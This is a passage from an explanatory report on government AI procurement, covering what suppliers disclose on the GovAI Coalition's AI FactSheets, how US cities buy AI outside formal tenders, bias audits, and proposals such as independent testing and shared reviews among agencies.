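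Strict terms are hardest on small suppliers. A large company can wait until its product passes a test to receive $1 million, but a small one may need the money to pay its staff. The agency could pay in smaller stages, which gives it less leverage over the supplier but may bring in more bids. It can also prepare the benchmark and run the tests itself. The UK Government advises buyers to give suppliers dummy data where possible, which would let a small company adapt its tool before the agency releases any real claims.

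A small supplier that builds on another company's language model should not have to guarantee training text it cannot see, but it can promise that its finished product will meet the limits on errors. That promise makes the supplier bear some of the risk from the other company's data, so it may charge more or decline to bid.

If only one or two companies sell a suitable tool, they can refuse the agency's terms. The way an agency buys can also reduce competition later. Sanchez-Graells, in *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, warns that public contracts could subsidise prototypes that suppliers still own. A supplier's exclusive rights could then justify awarding it the larger contract that follows without competition. An agency that starts with a pilot should therefore secure its rights to the labels, test results and documentation during the pilot, so that another company could take over.

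Several agencies can also buy together, which makes them a more valuable customer and lets them share specialists. The Playbook describes dynamic purchasing systems, which suppliers can join at any time, and frameworks, which are closed to new suppliers after they start. Dynamic purchasing systems may bring in more bidders, but the central purchasing body makes only basic checks on those bidders, so the agency has to check more itself.

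Joint buying will not help if every supplier refuses both disclosure and independent tests. For a UK public body, the Bridges judgment makes it risky to buy anyway, because the supplier's refusal does not remove the body's own duty. The body may have to build a simpler tool, keep the work with its staff or wait. These alternatives have drawbacks, and staff also make more errors with some groups than others, but the body can at least examine its own records and decisions.

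## What do suppliers disclose when governments ask about their data?

Public buyers have lacked basic facts about their AI products for years. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman sent public records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently did not know such things as what data a system had learned from or which facts it used to make decisions. Some officials may have known more, since a records request produces only what an agency has in writing and agrees to release.

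The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, tries to fill this gap with a form called the AI FactSheet. The form asks suppliers 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance, and they can answer at any length. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the coalition. It keeps a public registry of completed forms, and suppliers generally have to submit one to join.

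### What the completed forms contain

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much they disclosed, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

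The table shows the scores for training data, with an example of each.

| Score | Forms | What the supplier provides | Example |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | Little or no relevant information | Data for recognising objects in city streets, "collected with proprietary methods" |
| 2 | 10 | The type of data, without specifics | A residents' chatbot that learned from governments' own web pages |
| 3 | 7 | Specific data and training methods | A writing assistant that learned from a random sample of text from free accounts, with identifying details removed |

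Suppliers who scored 2 rarely said how they had obtained their data or which populations it represented. For example, the supplier of a tool for reviewing building permits wrote that it had used past project files from municipalities, but did not name the municipalities.

The scale measures disclosure, so a supplier with a score of 1 might have excellent data, and a score of 3 does not mean that the data suit the buyer. The writing assistant's supplier gave a specific answer, but a benefits agency still could not tell whether the free accounts belonged to people like its claimants.

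The answers on performance were no better. Suppliers gave no results on 21 of the 39 forms, although 18 of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. None of the 39 got the top score, and none of the reported tests used a public dataset. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", an overall figure that could hide a large gap in accuracy between groups.

Some suppliers answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. These results may matter to a buyer, but they don't measure errors. Suppliers did better at explaining what their products were for, and 16 forms got the top score for this.

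The suppliers had all chosen to complete a form, so these results may not hold for suppliers that avoid such schemes. The scale was not designed for the FactSheet, so the researchers had to decide which answers to score under each heading. They worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in the coalition during the project, which gave them good access but made them less independent.

### Why suppliers hold back and buyers still ask

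Suppliers gave the researchers several reasons for being cautious about disclosure. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning a competitor could get the answers through a public records request. Another said the company would not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal departments worried most.

Other suppliers could not answer because they had built their products on another firm's language model. Some suppliers suggested letting companies select a common model from a list instead. This would save everyone time, and the coalition could ask the model's developer for the missing details once.

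Suppliers also have an incentive to use the form as an advertisement because it appears in a public registry. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and others promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offered tireless support. Some buyers also had little interest in technical detail. A city finance specialist wanted to know how a product would solve the problem rather than how it worked.

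Buyers still find the form useful for starting a conversation. For example, one supplier wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. An agency can then ask who the reviewers are, how many outputs they check and whether their corrections reduce differences between groups. One official said a supplier had been more open because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha".

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the FactSheet to start discussions and not rely on it for technical evaluation. That is sensible, but the discussions only help if the agency can still reject the product.

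### Purchases that skip the questions

Many purchases never reach the stage where anyone would ask for a FactSheet. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Employees could often buy cheap AI tools with a government payment card, without a tender or a negotiated contract. Cities also accepted donated products, used free ones and joined contracts that other governments had negotiated.

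In some cities, the technology department learned about small purchases only after they were made. Price limits are meant to reserve the closest checks for the riskiest purchases, but an AI tool's price is a poor indicator of its risk. A caseworker who pays $20 a month for a chatbot to summarise claimants' letters could affect hundreds of decisions.

Johnson and colleagues go further and say that cities most often acquire AI outside formal tenders. This is plausible, but they interviewed staff and did not count purchases. They found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they did not interview suppliers or residents. Three of them also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

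When cities asked questions, suppliers often refused to answer, citing intellectual property. They withheld training data, and three city employees described suppliers that would not provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups. Answers could also be hard to use. One privacy manager said her department asked for performance figures but did not know what level was acceptable.

When suppliers refused to disclose information, the outcome depended on who could stop the purchase. In one city with a compulsory AI review, a director rejected a product because its supplier called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could not reject products, and purchases went ahead. A city that wants better answers therefore needs to give someone the authority to reject a purchase.

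Contracts do not seem to make up for these gaps. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Only 5.3% of the provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability, while 77% were boilerplate. These shares are hard to interpret, because one strict clause on error rates could protect people better than ten vague ones. It would be more useful to know how many contracts have at least one enforceable term on data.

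There is less evidence on what buyers put in their tenders. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) say that buyers rarely turn ethical principles into concrete requirements. But they based their own proposed requirements on earlier research and did not examine any tenders. They group these requirements under five headings, including human oversight and traceability, none of which covers the quality of training data.

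### Do disclosure rules reduce unequal errors?

None of these studies links a procurement rule on data to smaller differences in errors between groups. They examined forms, interviews and contracts, and did not test the products. A rule could lead suppliers to write better answers without changing their data or models.

A New York City hiring law provides some evidence about compulsory disclosure, although it is not a procurement rule. Since July 2023, the city has required annual bias audits of the automated tools employers use in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who found that only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing results. Employers with bad results may have kept them private, so the 96% does not show that most hiring tools treat groups equally.

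*Applied and Filtered* shows how much an auditor can learn when a supplier discloses little. It examined Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. The supplier did not explain how the platform matches people to jobs or share any fairness tests. The auditor instead used the agency's records of about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

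The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. In the records, the gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, so these gaps in outcomes were not necessarily gaps in errors. Gender was missing from 24% of the records.

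If Barcelona had introduced a disclosure rule in 2018, evaluators who compared only the years before and after might have credited the rule with all of the narrowing of the gap. A better study would also follow similar agencies without the rule. Suppose the gap in false positive rates falls from 12 points to 7 in agencies that adopt a rule and from 12 to 9 in those that do not. The rule might then explain 2 points of the 5-point improvement. Even that estimate could be too high if the agencies that adopted the rule also had more skilled staff.

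When the UK Home Office replaced its face-search algorithm, testing coincided with smaller gaps in error rates between groups. A single purchase can't show whether the tests caused the improvement, since general progress might have made the new algorithm better anyway. But the Home Office could choose based on measured errors, which most FactSheets would not have allowed.

### Would the proposed changes help?

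The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would stop suppliers from ignoring the questions, but they could still give uninformative answers. Suppliers already have to fill in the FactSheet to join the GovAI Coalition, which mainly checks whether the form is complete.

Suppliers can also meet vague requirements in ways that don't help the buyer. For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), a Harvard research lab looked for ways to follow the wording of the World Economic Forum's procurement guidelines while defeating their purpose. In one invented example, a supplier required to "test for bias" could run its product on 50 easy letters and truthfully report that it had tested for bias. Buyers without technical expertise might accept that answer.

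More precise questions, such as the housing agency's request for counts of training claims by group, would make this less likely. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish between minimum requirements, criteria for comparing bids and conditions for accepting the product. The agency could make the counts a minimum requirement and reject any bid without them.

A mandatory form in a tender would not cover tools that staff buy with a payment card. Three of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had set up AI reviews outside the formal procurement process, and such reviews can also cover free and cheap products. A short review based on the tool's use makes more sense than one based on its price. Staff who want a chatbot to draft meeting invitations could get quick approval, while those who want it to summarise benefit claims would have to answer the questions about data and errors.

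Suppliers usually report results on their own private datasets, so buyers cannot compare one supplier's results with another's. City staff told Johnson and colleagues that they would like someone else to vet products. An independent laboratory could do this by running every supplier's tool on the same claims and publishing the error rates by group.

Sanchez-Graells objects in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that the AI industry would largely set the benchmarks, even if a third party did the testing. This is a serious risk if suppliers choose the test cases or pay for a certificate that has no published standard. Public bodies could reduce this risk by choosing the test cases, the groups to compare and the acceptable gaps between them.

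Agencies could split the work of reviewing AI products. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* says many agencies buy ready-made AI without the expertise to check suppliers' claims. One agency's specialists could review a product's documents and share their questions and findings with the others. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments tell each other about their experience with suppliers.

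Agencies that share test results can also estimate error rates more precisely. Suppose three agencies each run the same version of a tool on 300 correctly paid seasonal workers, and it wrongly flags about 10% of them. The margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points for each agency alone, but about 2 points for all 900 workers together. The agencies must use the same threshold and the same definition of an overpayment, and they should compare their separate results before combining them. If the tool wrongly flags 4% of workers in one region and 16% in another, the combined rate would hide that difference.

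Sharing a contract is riskier than sharing a review. The Federation of American Scientists warns that when states join a contract another state negotiated, they may all be locked into the same terms. If the first state did not ask for error rates by group, dozens of towns could end up without them. A town should be able to use another agency's findings and keep its right to ask for more.

Confidential disclosure most directly addresses suppliers' stated concerns. Suppliers might tell an agency or its auditor where their data came from if competitors could not read the answer. The FactSheet study does not show how much difference this would make, because it scored public and restricted forms together. Agencies cannot promise more secrecy than public records law allows, so they would need to work out with their lawyers what they can protect before asking suppliers to disclose.

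If suppliers' answers stay secret, the people a system affects cannot check them or use them to challenge a decision. An agency can limit this harm by publishing the counts of people in the training data and the error rates by group.
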